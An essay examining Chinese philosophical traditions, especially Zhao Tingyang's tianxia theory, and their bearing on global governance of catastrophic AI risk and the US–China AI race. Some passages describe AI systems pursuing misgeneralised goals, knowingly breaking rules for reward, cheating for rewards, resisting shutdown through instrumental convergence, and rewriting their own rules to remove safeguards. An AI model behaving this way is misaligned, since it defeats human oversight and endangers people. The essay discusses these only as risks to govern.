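# Chinese intellectual traditions and the global governance of AI risk

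## The ideas, the authors and the documents involved

The global governance of AI risk is the attempt by governments to agree on rules that keep artificial intelligence from doing harm too large for any one country to contain. China and the United States lead the development of the technology, so such rules would achieve little without both. Chinese writers have their own ideas about what joint rules should be based on, drawn from texts more than two thousand years old, contemporary philosophers, and documents issued by the Chinese Communist Party and the government. These sources differ greatly in authority, so a quotation from Confucius, for example, is not evidence of what a ministry intends.

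### Catastrophic risk and the race between states

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of essential systems. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Everyday usage is looser. Gittings (2024), a former East Asia editor of The Guardian, notes in *China's Perception of Existential Risk* that most writers also count the collapse of civilization as existential. He adds that an online search for "China" and "existential risk" mostly turns up Western politicians who call China itself an "existential threat". Gittings left AI out of his own study. He considered it less dangerous than nuclear war, pandemics or climate change, unless its misuse set off a nuclear war.

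A catastrophe could begin with people misusing AI, for instance to develop a biological weapon, or with loss of control (*shikong* in Chinese), in which humans can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), such a system would need the capabilities to undermine oversight, a tendency to use them against human intentions, and a setting that gives it enough access to do damage. The tendency need not involve malice. In one experiment the report describes, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned the wrong goal, and its behavior in training had not revealed this.

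In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI agents could not yet work alone for long enough to bring about a loss of control. By October, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, could cite investigations of a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward. Experts disagree widely about the odds of something worse. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38% and 51% gave at least a one-in-ten chance to disasters such as a permanent loss of human control. Median forecasts for human extinction are often closer to 5%.

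AI risk becomes a problem between states because a country that develops AI quickly keeps the gains while every country shares the danger. Rendall and colleagues identify three ways a race could end badly for a state that enters it: a rival may win, fear of falling behind may start a war, or humans may lose control of what the winner builds. A state that slows down alone is still exposed to all three.

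Game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, makes the trap more precise. Roussel and colleagues model two states that can each race toward superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) or pause. They set the value of a safe victory at 1 and the chance that racing ends in catastrophe at 15%, and they write C for the cost of that catastrophe. A stripped-down version of their model shows the mechanism. Suppose the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and a state that races always beats one that pauses. One state's expected result is then:

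| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **It pauses** | 0.5 | −0.15C |
| **It races** | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

If its rival races, a state always does better to race too, because pausing would give up its chance of winning without reducing the risk. If the rival pauses, racing is better only when 0.85 − 0.15C is more than 0.5, that is, when C is below about 2.3. Below that figure the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and both end up worse off than if they had paused. Above it they are in a trust dilemma, in which each would rather pause as long as it believes the other will. The full model adds uncertainty and a gap in capability, which produce two more cases. In one, catastrophe looks so bad that both states pause. In the other, the leader pauses and the state behind races to catch up.

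Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), argue that a real race to superintelligence would be a trust dilemma, because states value their survival above all and everyone's extinction is as bad for the winner as for the loser. That may be right, but Roussel and colleagues point out that governments act on the cost they perceive. They cite a poll in which 64% of Americans said that superintelligence should wait until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, but this doesn't show how Beijing perceives that cost. Whether the United States and China face a trust dilemma depends in part on what Chinese leaders believe about loss of control, and on what Americans think those leaders believe. Much of the evidence on both points comes from texts.

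### Classical sources, living philosophers, party-state documents

Four classical schools come up most often. Confucianism seeks order through family duty, ritual and the moral self-cultivation of ruler and subject. Daoism teaches people to follow the *dao*, the way in which heaven, earth and humans move together, and to adapt rather than insist on fixed plans. Buddhism, which reached China from India during the Han dynasty, teaches that all sentient beings are equal and that the world we perceive is impermanent. Legalism relies on published law, reward and punishment rather than the ruler's virtue, and the Qin state used it to build the centralized empire it founded in 221 BCE.

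Song, in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, names the first three as China's dominant schools and leaves out Legalism. This omission is common, and it makes Chinese thought seem more focused on harmony. *‘Thinking through the world’* (2022) identifies tianxia and the Qin's centralized state as the two ideas that ancient China developed for ordering large human spaces, and finds that both shaped later history. The classics have great cultural authority, but nobody alive can settle what they mean, and everyone who quotes them chooses which passages to use.

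The living philosophers include Zhao Tingyang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, whose "tianxia system" is a modern proposal for a world order that excludes no people. Xu Jilin reads the same tradition differently in *The New Tianxia* (2018), the English version of a 2015 essay. They speak for themselves, even when a state institution pays their salary, but their ideas can still influence policy. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, from the newsletter logogram, not all Chinese policy comes from Xi Jinping, and intellectuals and scientists help to frame it.

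Party-state documents need a ranking of their own. By political weight, and as a rule of thumb, it runs like this:

1. A speech by the top leader. It creates no legal duty, but officials and companies take their direction from it. The main case for AI is Xi's address to the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Rebecca Arcesati, one of the specialists in DigiChina's *Forum* on the event, notes that outsiders had seen only summaries of his richest earlier remarks on AI.
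2. A law, which the legislature passes and which binds companies and officials. A draft law binds no one.
3. An initiative or action plan from a ministry or agency. The Cyberspace Administration of China and the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, both issued one around the Shanghai conference.
4. A framework from a standards body. The AI Safety Governance Framework, a risk catalogue from the cybersecurity standards committee TC260, is non-binding in all three of its versions (2024, 2025 and 2026).
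5. An essay in a Party journal such as *Qiushi*. It shows which arguments the Party is willing to print, and commits nobody to act on them.

If the documents were ranked by legal force alone, the law would come first and the speech would not be ranked at all. A low-ranking document can still have a large effect. Technical standards rank far below a leader's speech, but a company must file its AI model with the Cyberspace Administration and meet that agency's standards before launching it in China, as China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) explains.

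### Tianxia from the Zhou kings to the present

Tianxia, "all under heaven", is a Chinese term for the whole world seen as one political and moral space. The historian Peter Zarrow traces it to bronzes of the Zhou dynasty, which took power in the eleventh century BCE. His *All under Heaven* (2025), a review of Zhao's book of that name, recounts Zhao's view that the Shang, whom the Zhou overthrew, had treated heaven's favor as the property of one clan. In Zhao's account, the Zhou claimed instead that heaven gives its mandate to the virtuous, whoever they are, a claim not naturally limited to any one people or territory.

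The Book of Odes contains a much-quoted statement of tianxia ("all under heaven"). In James Legge's translation of the poem *Bei Shan*, hosted by the Chinese Text Project, the line reads "Under the wide heaven, All is the king's land", and the poem adds that everyone within the land's sea-boundaries is the king's servant. The speaker is an overworked officer who brings up the king's universal rule to complain that the work falls on him alone. In practice, the Zhou kings ruled through vassals who largely governed themselves, and their "world" was only the part they knew. Later thinkers divided tianxia into concentric rings. Dong Zhongshu, a Confucian of the Han dynasty, put the nation at the center, the feudal kingdoms around it, and the barbarians outside.

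The "Liyun" chapter of the Book of Rites gives *tianxia* a gentler sense. Confucius, leaving a sacrifice, sighs over the condition of his home state and recalls an age of *tianxia wei gong*, "the world belongs to all", when people chose the talented and able and did not love only their own parents and children. Legge translates the phrase as "a public and common spirit ruled all under the sky", in the Chinese Text Project's *Li Yun*. A few lines later, on a page that JainQQ reproduces, that age is over and "the kingdom is a family inheritance". Both "all under the sky" and "the kingdom" translate *tianxia*. The two ages differ in whether power passes to the worthy or to the ruler's sons. These lines do not set out how separate states should deal with one another.

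That question arose from contact with Europe. In 1793 a British embassy under George Macartney asked the Qianlong emperor to ease restrictions on trade, and he refused. Britain later defeated China in two wars. The Treaty of Tianjin (1858) obliged the Qing court to treat Britain as a sovereign equal, and after Japan's victory in 1895 Korea ceased to be a Chinese tributary. Sun (2022), introducing a journal issue on the subject, cites the scholar Ma Rong's account of how China came to redefine itself in the vocabulary of Western political science. The new vocabulary was useful because a sovereign state could resist foreign control on grounds that foreign powers themselves recognized.

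Tianxia remained an ideal into the twentieth century. Around 1900 the reformer Kang Youwei imagined a world without states, and Sun Yat-sen, a founder of the Chinese republic, took *tianxia wei gong* as a slogan. Rigby recounts in *Tianxia 天下* that in the 1950s the editor Chu Anping warned that China had become a "Party Empire" (*dang tianxia*). The authorities branded Chu a rightist, and the word *tianxia* largely dropped out of public debate. Zhao's first major book on tianxia, published in 2005, did much to revive it.

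Scholars dispute how inclusive the old order was. Zhao holds that it had no outside. Zarrow answers that Koreans and Vietnamese, despite extensive contact with China, hardly thought of themselves as insiders and worked hard to keep their borders. He sees historical tianxia as a way to make empire look legitimate. The evidence he presents makes his the safer reading of the history, but it does not settle whether the idea could serve another purpose now.

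Chinese officials have also used the word tianxia. Xi quoted the Liyun line to a meeting of foreign political parties in 2017. Tang (2025), in *Rethinking Tianxia and Global Governance in 2025*, also finds an echo of tianxia in Xi's talk of "civilisational dialogue" and "mutual learning", but neither phrase contains the word, so the resemblance is weak evidence of a doctrine. Even the direct quotation shows only that Xi found a famous line useful, as Sun Yat-sen had.

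### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a translator into English has to choose. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University that translates Chinese policy texts, translated a clause in a draft AI law as saying that the State "assures the safety of AI", and added a note that the word could equally mean "security". If it means "safety", the State is promising that AI will not injure people, whether through a fault or loss of control, while if it means "security", the State is promising protection against attackers and threats to the state.

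The title of a finished national standard is ambiguous in the same way. CSET translates it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, but "Basic Security Requirements" would be just as faithful. The contents do not settle which translation is better. CSET described an earlier version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*, as addressing some cybersecurity concerns but mainly meant to stop AI from producing content the Party objects to, including pornography, copyright infringement and criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. China Media Project found much the same in standards that took effect in November 2025. These require developers to guard against 31 "main *anquan* risks", the first of which are violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity.

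So when a Chinese official promises AI *anquan*, they may mean protection from a runaway system, a hacked one, or a chatbot that discusses Taiwan's democracy. In June 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw China beginning to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks. A month later, China Media Project warned Western readers against assuming that Beijing shares their idea of safety. Both can be right, because *anquan* covers catastrophic risks as well as political ones. The word *kekong*, "controllable", is also ambiguous. Arcesati notes that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

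### Who counts as Chinese or Western

Chinese thinkers disagree about AI and about tianxia. Song, who directs the Berggruen Institute's China center, reports that Confucian scholars seem the most alarmed about AI, because robots that care for the old threaten the family bonds on which Confucian ethics rests. Yet some Confucians and Daoists are considering whether AIs might be companions or friends, and many Chinese philosophers doubt that machines will surpass human intelligence. China Books Review's *All Under Heaven* (2025) lists the historian Ge Zhaoguang among the critics of tianxia's muddled accounts of history. Rigby quotes Yan Xuetong, an international relations scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, who told an interviewer that Zhao's books concern "philosophy, rather than … the real world". Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence,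 though Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap toward it with more than $53 billion in investment.

Views described as "Western" vary at least as widely. In 2024 a commission of the US Congress proposed a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI first. In October 2025 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. The American Enterprise Institute replied that a pause would give China an enormous advantage. Chinese experts also contributed to some of the work regarded as the Western view of AI risk. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua were senior advisers on a report by Bengio and colleagues, and China nominated a member of its advisory panel.

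## Tianxia as a theory of world order

Zhao Tingyang takes the idea of tianxia from the Zhou kings but does not defend everything they did with it. In *Tianxia System for a Future World and Peace in the Future*, an interview with a Russian journal, Zhao (2024) said he was "not interested in historical ideas about Tianxia" and was thinking about what the concept could mean today. His 2005 book, *The Tianxia System*, gives the word three meanings: the physical world in which people live, a shared world of hearts and minds, and a political system with room for everybody. This system is a network, without the ranked authority and single center of the ancient version. Zhao now regards that book as only an introduction to the complete theory he set out in *All under Heaven* (2016), which also tries to explain why people and states should want such a system.

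### Why coexistence comes first

Zhao starts from the premise that existence presupposes coexistence. No being except God, he says, can exist outside society. In November 2019 philosophers met at the Free University of Berlin to discuss the German edition of the 2016 book. *Berlin debates*, by Zhao, Feger and colleagues, presents the philosophers' objections and Zhao's answers. He argues there that to exist is to try to go on existing, which people can only do among others who might harm them. Anyone who wants to survive will therefore put safety ahead of gain, and the safety has to be mutual because a threatened neighbor retaliates.

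Zhao conceded that this was pure theory and that no practical strategy followed from it. The argument also has a gap, because the fact that nobody can live alone doesn't mean a person must live on good terms with everyone. A slave owner, for example, can coexist with slaves for a lifetime without being on good terms with them.

Zhao uses this premise to define politics as the art of turning hostility into hospitality. By this definition war is a failure of politics, whereas the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz described it as the continuation of politics. Samuel Huntington, the American political scientist who predicted a clash of civilizations, is both an opponent and an influence. Zhao told the Berlin meeting that he had long trusted Immanuel Kant's theory of peace, until he concluded that it works only between states with similar values and institutions and so offers no solution to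 the conflicts that worried Huntington. He added that deterrence, sanctions and the balancing of power have never resolved a deep conflict either. That seems unfair to deterrence, since keeping a conflict cold for forty years is an achievement even if nobody resolves it.

Zhao also makes an argument from self-interest in *Can This Ancient Chinese Philosophy Save Us from Global Chaos*. He describes an "imitation test" in which each player pursues their own interest and copies whatever works for the others, so no strategy keeps its advantage for long. A strategy is irrational if it defeats itself once everyone has copied it, and Zhao thinks only strategies that put coexistence first will survive.

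Roussel and colleagues' model of an AI race illustrates this. In the simplified version, with the loss from a catastrophe set at 1, a state that races while its rival pauses has an expected payoff of 0.70. Once the rival copies it, each can expect only 0.275, compared with 0.5 if both had paused. Racing therefore fails the test. But the test assumes that the rival has time to copy, and a state that expects to win outright in the first round has little reason to worry about the second.

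### The three constitutional concepts

Zhao builds his future world system on three "constitutional concepts": internalization of the world, relational rationality and Confucian improvement.

In *A Political World Philosophy in terms of All-under-heaven (Tian-xia)*, Zhao calls the present globe a "non-world" because no universally accepted institution governs it. Internalization of the world means bringing every nation into one shared system, which Zhao compares to Noah's Ark. He reasons that a system without outsiders has no negative externalities, the economic term for harms that fall on outsiders.

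The claim about externalities is incomplete. A factory that fouls a river harms the people downstream even when they live in the same country, though sharing a country gives them a court or a government to complain to. Internalizing such harm therefore depends on institutions, and Zhao does propose some. He told the Berlin meeting that tianxia would leave nation-states in place, with control of their domestic affairs, and add a layer above them with a world constitution to handle problems such as nuclear weapons, climate change, financial crises and AI. In his view the United Nations does not provide this layer, because its power is no higher than that of its members.

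Zhao expects states to join a tianxia system because they would benefit from it. He draws on the example of the Zhou, a small kingdom that suddenly had to rule many others, some of them stronger, after it overthrew the Shang. As the Asian Review of Books summarizes his account in *“Redefining a Philosophy for World Governance” by Zhao Tingyang*, the Zhou's solution was a system in which each state gained more by joining than by staying out.

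Relational rationality is a rule of choice that puts reducing mutual hostility before seeking the largest gain for oneself. Zhao wants it to work alongside ordinary self-interested reasoning rather than replace it. In Berlin, the philosopher Walter Pfannkuche doubted that people need the extra concept. He pointed out that someone who cares only about personal gain still has a reason to keep basic rules, because other people refuse to deal with cheats.

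Zhao answered with deliberately absurd arithmetic. Self-interest rarely produces a fair exchange (1 + 1 = 2), and it can lead to mutual ruin (1 − 1 = 0) or a winner who takes everything (2 + 0 = 2). Relational rationality aims at 1 + 1 = 3, because people who trust each other save the effort of guarding against each other. His example was Chinese villages where neighbors used to build each other's houses and bring in each other's crops without pay and without keeping accounts.

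The example shows that trust is valuable, which Pfannkuche had not denied. Self-interest and relational rationality lead to different choices when a hostile act would be advantageous. A self-interested person commits the act if the gain is large enough, whereas someone who puts relational rationality first accepts a smaller gain to avoid making an enemy, though Zhao doesn't say how much smaller.

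### Confucian improvement in numbers

Confucian improvement is the most exact of the concepts. It comes from a saying of Confucius, which Zhao translates as saying that one is improved "if and only if" one lets others improve. A proposed change passes this test if one party gains if and only if every party gains.

Economists have weaker tests. A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It passes the Kaldor-Hicks test if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, even if they never do so. Suppose two states start with five units of benefit each, written (5, 5):

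| New position | Kaldor-Hicks | Pareto | Confucian improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **(12, 4)** | passes | fails | fails |
| **(9, 5)** | passes | passes | fails |
| **(7, 6)** | passes | passes | passes |

In the middle row, the first state moves from 5 to 9 and the second loses nothing, so the change passes the Pareto test. The second state's defense minister might well object, because the first state can spend its four extra units on weapons. Between rivals, falling behind can be dangerous even for a state that is no poorer than before. Zhao's addition, Confucian improvement, guards against this by requiring that the other state gain too.

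However, the test blocks harmless progress. The total is 14 at (9, 5) but 13 at (7, 6). If the first state can transfer one unit to the second, they can reach (8, 6), which passes the test and keeps the total at 14, so in many cases the test amounts to a requirement to share. But some benefits are hard to share, and among nearly two hundred states at least one will often gain nothing. A malaria vaccine would help much of Africa but not Iceland, so the test, taken literally, rules out the vaccine unless Iceland also gains something.

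Any party that would gain nothing can therefore veto a change and demand something in return for lifting the veto. In the two-state example, there are four new units to divide, and outcomes of (8.9, 5.1) and (5.1, 8.9) both satisfy Zhao's formula. The formula leaves the whole range between them to bargaining, where the more patient or more ruthless state will probably do better.

The starting point also matters. Luise Müller, a legal scholar in Dresden, asked Zhao in Berlin what baseline he uses to judge what counts as an advantage. From an unequal start of (9, 1), a move to (10, 1.1) passes, while a move to (8, 4) fails because the richer state loses. The same difficulty arises with a treaty to prevent a disaster. If two states at (5, 5) are drifting toward (2, 2), an agreement that leaves them at (4, 4) is a loss compared with today but a gain compared with (2, 2). Zhao answered Müller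 by explaining why coexistence comes first, which doesn't settle which baseline to use.

### A golden rule and a two-stage vote

Zhao also rewrites the golden rule. Its traditional negative form forbids people from doing to others what they would not want done to themselves. Zhao objects that this makes one's own preferences the measure of everyone else's. For example, a government that sees nothing wrong with censorship could export it without breaking the rule. His version forbids doing to others what *they* would not like. It protects people with unusual values much better than the old rule did, but it also seems to protect anyone who objects to enforcement, such as a state that breaks a treaty and does not want to be sanctioned.

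Zhao proposes making decisions through a "smart democracy" with a two-stage vote. The public first votes on what is desirable, and experts then decide which of its choices are feasible. The experts can reject the public's choices but can't substitute their own.

Zhao traces the idea to Jizi, a statesman who advised the early Zhou. Jizi's scheme had five votes, one each for the ruler, the ministers, the common people and two forms of divination. If both divinations went against a plan, it was rejected, even if all the human voters supported it. Zhao argues that people then trusted divination much as people today trust science, so he replaces divination with science. The version he presented in Berlin has three votes, one each for the public, a committee of scientists and a committee of humanities scholars.

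Zhao refined the public stage in a conversation with the sociologist Sari Hanafi, reported in *Tianxia System and Smart Democracy* (Hanafi 2024). Each citizen would cast one vote for and one against, and the option with the best net score would win. A candidate with 41% for and 11% against (net 30) would beat one with 51% for and 31% against (net 20). Zhao thinks dislikes matter at least as much as likes. Hanafi asked who would appoint the experts, since they often split along political lines. "Nomination is always a problem," Zhao replied, and he suggested relying on reputation, for instance by choosing scientists who have won major prizes.

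Zhao's knowledge-weighted vote can conflict with Confucian improvement. A majority and a committee together could impose a policy on a country that gains nothing from it, which Confucian improvement forbids. They could also reject a policy that would benefit everybody. Zhao intends the vote for the new tianxia, but he leaves unclear which principle takes priority when the two conflict.

### The Berlin objections

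Much of the Berlin debate concerned what Zhao's concepts leave out. Müller asked what would sustain cooperation, since even if every state accepts Confucian improvement, each needs some assurance that the others will act on it. She asked whether a central authority would punish states that did not, whether Zhao was relying on altruism, or whether he expected cooperation to emerge by itself.

Zhao did not choose among these. He called altruism too rare to support a stable order, and political authority too likely to become dictatorship. He also distrusted democracy, because a selfish public can be as dangerous as a selfish ruler. He hoped for an institution built on relational rationality but admitted he had no plan for putting it into practice.

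The AI race shows why Müller's question matters. With the loss from a catastrophe again set at 1, a move from mutual racing (0.275, 0.275) to a mutual pause (0.5, 0.5) is a Confucian improvement. Yet a state that then secretly resumes racing has an expected payoff of 0.70, while its rival's falls to −0.15. Zhao's test classifies this cheating as a violation but gives neither state a way to detect or stop it.

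Stefan Gosepath, a philosopher at the Free University, raised the problem of unequal power. He argued that if one party is strong enough to dominate the others for a long time, it is rational for that party to keep doing so. It can give its subjects an occasional small benefit and claim that everyone is gaining. Pfannkuche similarly argued that slavery leaves room for Pareto improvements. The stricter test does not exclude slavery either, since a master who grows richer and feeds the slaves a little better satisfies it.

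Zhao agreed that the danger was real. He replied that Confucian improvement does not promise everyone the same level of welfare, and that too much enthusiasm for equality could cause a "heat death" of civilization. He also said that morality exists only because all human beings are weak, which he called lucky. If no one can be sure of staying dominant, everyone has a reason to cooperate. This is a better answer than his remarks on equality, but it makes the theory depend on the balance of power. The winner of a race to superintelligence might no longer have to worry about losing its position.

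When Christian Neuhäuser, a philosopher from Dortmund, asked which equal rights people would have, Zhao proposed "prepaid human rights". Everyone receives all human rights at birth, as if on credit, and anyone who violates another person's right loses the corresponding right. Zhao wants duties to come first, arguing that a duty logically entails a right, while a right does not entail a duty in the same way. Extending the idea to states would help deal with treaty-breakers, because they would forfeit the protection of the revised golden rule, though someone would still have to judge who broke the treaty.

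Zhao was more willing to concede points about individual freedom. Hans Feger, who chaired the debate, contrasted Kant's autonomous individual with the Confucian person, who is defined by relationships and duties. He added that Confucian values had helped autocrats stay in power. Zhao accepted that Chinese philosophy lacks a concept of autonomy, said its absence had caused China many disasters, and wanted to introduce it.

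Zhao fared less well in the exchange about consent, where Pfannkuche found that Zhao's account of legitimacy was circular. On that account, rules are legitimate if everyone agrees to them. Since that is impossible, a majority will have to do, but majorities can choose badly, so the real standard is *minxin*, "the people's hearts". Zhao then explains *minxin* as what is good for everyone and what everyone would therefore accept, which leads back to universal agreement. He admitted the circularity and said that philosophy probably can't avoid such circles.

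Zhao then distinguished what people want from what they need, and compared the public to students who may not want to learn what is good for them. He said no constitution has ever had everyone's consent, so the closest thing to universal consent is a system chosen through reason. Robin Celikates, another philosopher at the Free University, had asked who gets to define the common interest, since defining it is already a political act. Zhao wanted to derive the definition from the conditions of existence so that it would not favor any culture's values, but people will disagree about those conditions too. Under his golden rule, other people determine what they do not want, but under his theory of legitimacy, experts can overrule them about what they need, so a small country invited to join the system would want to know which applies to it.

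### Whether tianxia puts China at the center

Critics of the theory most often object that the old tianxia was a hierarchy with China on top, and that a new one would be too. Xu admires the old order's universal values but writes that the empire's expansion was "replete with violence, subjugation, and enslavement".

Ge Zhaoguang, a historian at Fudan University in Shanghai, objects that the historical tianxia did distinguish insiders from outsiders and superiors from inferiors. The political scientist William Callahan sees Zhao's proposal as a new hegemony that updates imperial China's hierarchy. *Why “All Under Heaven” is Wrong* (Hopwood-Phillips, 2025), a hostile review of a later book by Zhao, adds that the Mongols and the Manchus each fought the Chinese for decades before founding their dynasties. Hopwood-Phillips argues that if tianxia could not prevent those wars, it probably served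 afterward to reconcile the Chinese to foreign rule.

Zhao's main reply is that he isn't writing history. Sun Xiangchen, a philosopher at Fudan, told the Berlin meeting that the ideal had never been realized and that later practice was despotic. Zhao answered that although the Zhou had invented the concept, the theory was his own, and what they actually did mattered little to it. He had deliberately removed the hierarchy and the dominant center.

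This reply answers the complaint about hierarchy, but if Zhao rules out the Zhou record as evidence against the theory, he can't also use it as support. He does so in his essay on global chaos, where he writes that the Zhou proved perpetual peace possible within a culturally similar region. Ralph Weber, a political theorist at Basel, likewise observed in Berlin that a defender of tianxia can advance or retreat as the argument requires, because tianxia is both something that once existed and something still to come.

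Weber also suspected that the book implicitly casts present-day China as the new core of the world. Hopwood-Phillips went further, saying that Zhao won't admit how terrible a China-centered authoritarian order would be. In the 2024 interview, Zhao called the fear of a China-centered system "completely unfounded". He described tianxia as a world for all peoples and said that domination is becoming self-defeating because the dominated resist.

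The text of the theory supports Zhao in this argument. None of the three concepts gives China a special position, and the revised golden rule counts against any empire whose members do not want it. Hopwood-Phillips points out that China refused to join Japan's wartime "Greater East Asia Co-Prosperity Sphere", which he considers a tianxia-like order under Japanese leadership. By Zhao's rule, China was entitled to refuse, and so were the Koreans and Vietnamese who once guarded their borders against China. The theory's weakness is enforcement, as Müller found. A powerful government could use the language of inclusion while ignoring the tests, and Zhao offers no institution that could prevent this.

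He insists that tianxia theory is not a guide for governments. In 2024 he called it "a political philosophy, not a political strategy", and he has never studied diplomacy. The system would need conditions that do not exist yet, including AI and a powerful new energy source such as nuclear fusion, a world currency, a single world tax rate and major political changes within individual countries. He also said that tianxia is "not a community", because communities need common beliefs and his system is for people who do not share any. The official phrase "community with a shared future for humanity" may therefore not be his theory in practice, although Hopwood-Phillips describes it as a tianxia label.

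### Who may bind a powerful state

Other Chinese thinkers draw on the same traditions but disagree with Zhao about what could restrain a powerful state such as China or the United States. Zhao proposes an authority above all states that would deal only with world-scale problems. Xu Jilin, Yan Xuetong and Qin Yaqing would not place any authority above powerful states.

Xu's "new tianxia" has no center and treats all nation-states as equals, but he holds that their sovereignty is "not absolute, but subject to outer constraints". The constraints come from a thin set of principles that different civilizations already share, an idea he takes from the American philosopher John Rawls. Xu applies this to his own government, criticizing Chinese foreign ministry spokespeople for replying to outsiders that a matter concerns China's sovereignty and "core interests", an argument that can persuade only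 China's own side. Yet he names no body that would decide when a government had broken the shared principles. *Whither Chinese IR* (Chu 2020) examines Xu's theory because it sets out to avoid ethnocentrism, but still finds internal tensions in it.

Yan wants the powerful state to restrain itself. According to Puranen (2019), his school at Tsinghua University applies ancient ideas of moral leadership to present-day politics, drawing on the Confucian Xunzi and the Legalist Han Feizi. Under Yan's ideal of "humane authority", a leading state keeps its promises and follows the rules it expects of others, so that they accept its leadership willingly. It has a practical reason to do this, since a state that breaks its word loses followers. But the leading state still decides for itself whether to show restraint, and Yan assumes that some state will lead.

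Qin, a former president of China Foreign Affairs University, argues in his relational theory that states' relations shape what they want and what they can do, rather than following from interests they already have. A powerful state is bound to the extent that it needs its partners' trust, and global governance consists largely of maintaining relations through negotiation. This describes fairly well how states restrain each other when they expect to deal with one another for decades, but such relations are less likely to restrain a state that believes it will soon no longer need partners.

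## The argument that dangerous AI requires a world authority

Zhao would have a tianxia system handle world-scale problems, including AI. He argued for this in a 2018 essay and again in a short book, *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Ding recounts in *The Bostrom of China?*, an issue of a newsletter of translations from Chinese, that Zhao begins with four near-term worries. The first is a paradox about self-driving cars, which he distinguishes from the trolley problem (whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five). The second is unemployment, and in discussing it he argues that Marx failed to predict high technology. He also fears that AI will estrange people from one another and that armies will use it as a weapon.

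Superintelligence is a different kind of danger, because Zhao thinks it could end human existence. He sets three conditions for making it safe:

- practically unlimited energy, for instance from very efficient solar power, so that humans and superintelligence do not compete for resources
- a self-destruct mechanism, a kind of bomb inside the AI that goes off if the AI tries to modify its own programming
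- a tianxia system, to bring capital and political power under control

### Zhao's three premises

The case for the tianxia system rests on three premises:

1. An AI that can reflect on its own rules can rewrite them, and such a machine would threaten human existence.
2. States and companies in competition with one another will not restrain it.
3. Only an authority over the whole world could do so.

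Zhao devotes most of his effort to the premise about rewriting rules. Zhou explains in *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, a review of the book, that Zhao regards today's AI as a Turing machine, the mathematical model of a computer that follows fixed instructions. It has no point of view and cannot deal properly with questions about itself. A "super Turing machine" with free will could change its own programs and society's norms to suit its needs. Zhao thinks the decisive step might be the machine having its own language, as versatile as human language, in which it could reinterpret and redefine every program it runs on.

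According to Zhou, Zhao holds that only a tianxia system can manage the world's technological risks, by using global authority to limit high-risk behavior.

### Self-consciousness or capability

Zhao (2019), in *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?*, writes that the danger of AI will come from self-consciousness "rather than its capacity". This is hard to accept, because the agent that kept returning to the coin's old position pursued a goal its makers never intended, although it had no inner life. In a more powerful agent with a more important task, the same error could do great harm.

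Several Chinese researchers explain the danger without mentioning consciousness. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), the AI scientist Zeng Yi warns that a superintelligence's capabilities could amplify even a small deviation from human values into a catastrophe. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), co-written by Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, traces a possible irreversible loss of control to growing capability and autonomy. At a Shanghai forum described in Fudan University's *Exploring the Ethical Frontier of Machines and Humanity's Future* (2025), the philosopher Yan Hongxiu listed four ways in which alignment, or making an AI's goals match human ones, can fail. All four could occur in an unconscious machine: defects in training, cheating for rewards, goals that generalize wrongly to new situations, and instrumental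 convergence (the tendency of very different goals to require the same means, such as resources and staying switched on).

Zhao's own energy condition also weakens his argument. He wants abundant energy so that humans and machines won't compete for it, but a machine needs energy whether or not it is conscious. He adds that AI would be most dangerous if it learned human desires, emotions and values, since he believes all hostility comes from these. But a machine could harm people without hostility, for example by taking a city's electricity to finish a calculation.

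Consciousness may not be enough to make an AI dangerous either. Wang and Ma argue in *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society* that a conscious AI could live with humans in a harmonious society. They support this with game theory and evolutionary theory, which both describe how cooperation can arise among self-interested beings.

On a more charitable reading, Zhao uses "self-consciousness" mainly to mean the ability to represent and change one's own rules. That ability matters because a machine that can rewrite its rules can also remove its safeguards. But it is a capability, and an engineer can test for it without first solving the problem of consciousness. This reading makes the premise plausible but removes the contrast between self-consciousness and "capacity".

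If only a conscious machine is dangerous, regulators can safely let companies make unconscious ones as powerful as they like, but if capability is enough, the limits have to come much earlier. Nielsen goes further in *ASI existential risk*, arguing that the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would give people, including easier access to dangerous technologies. He thinks many people wrongly dismiss existential risk because they find a rogue machine implausible. Someone who finds Zhao's conscious machine implausible could make the same mistake.

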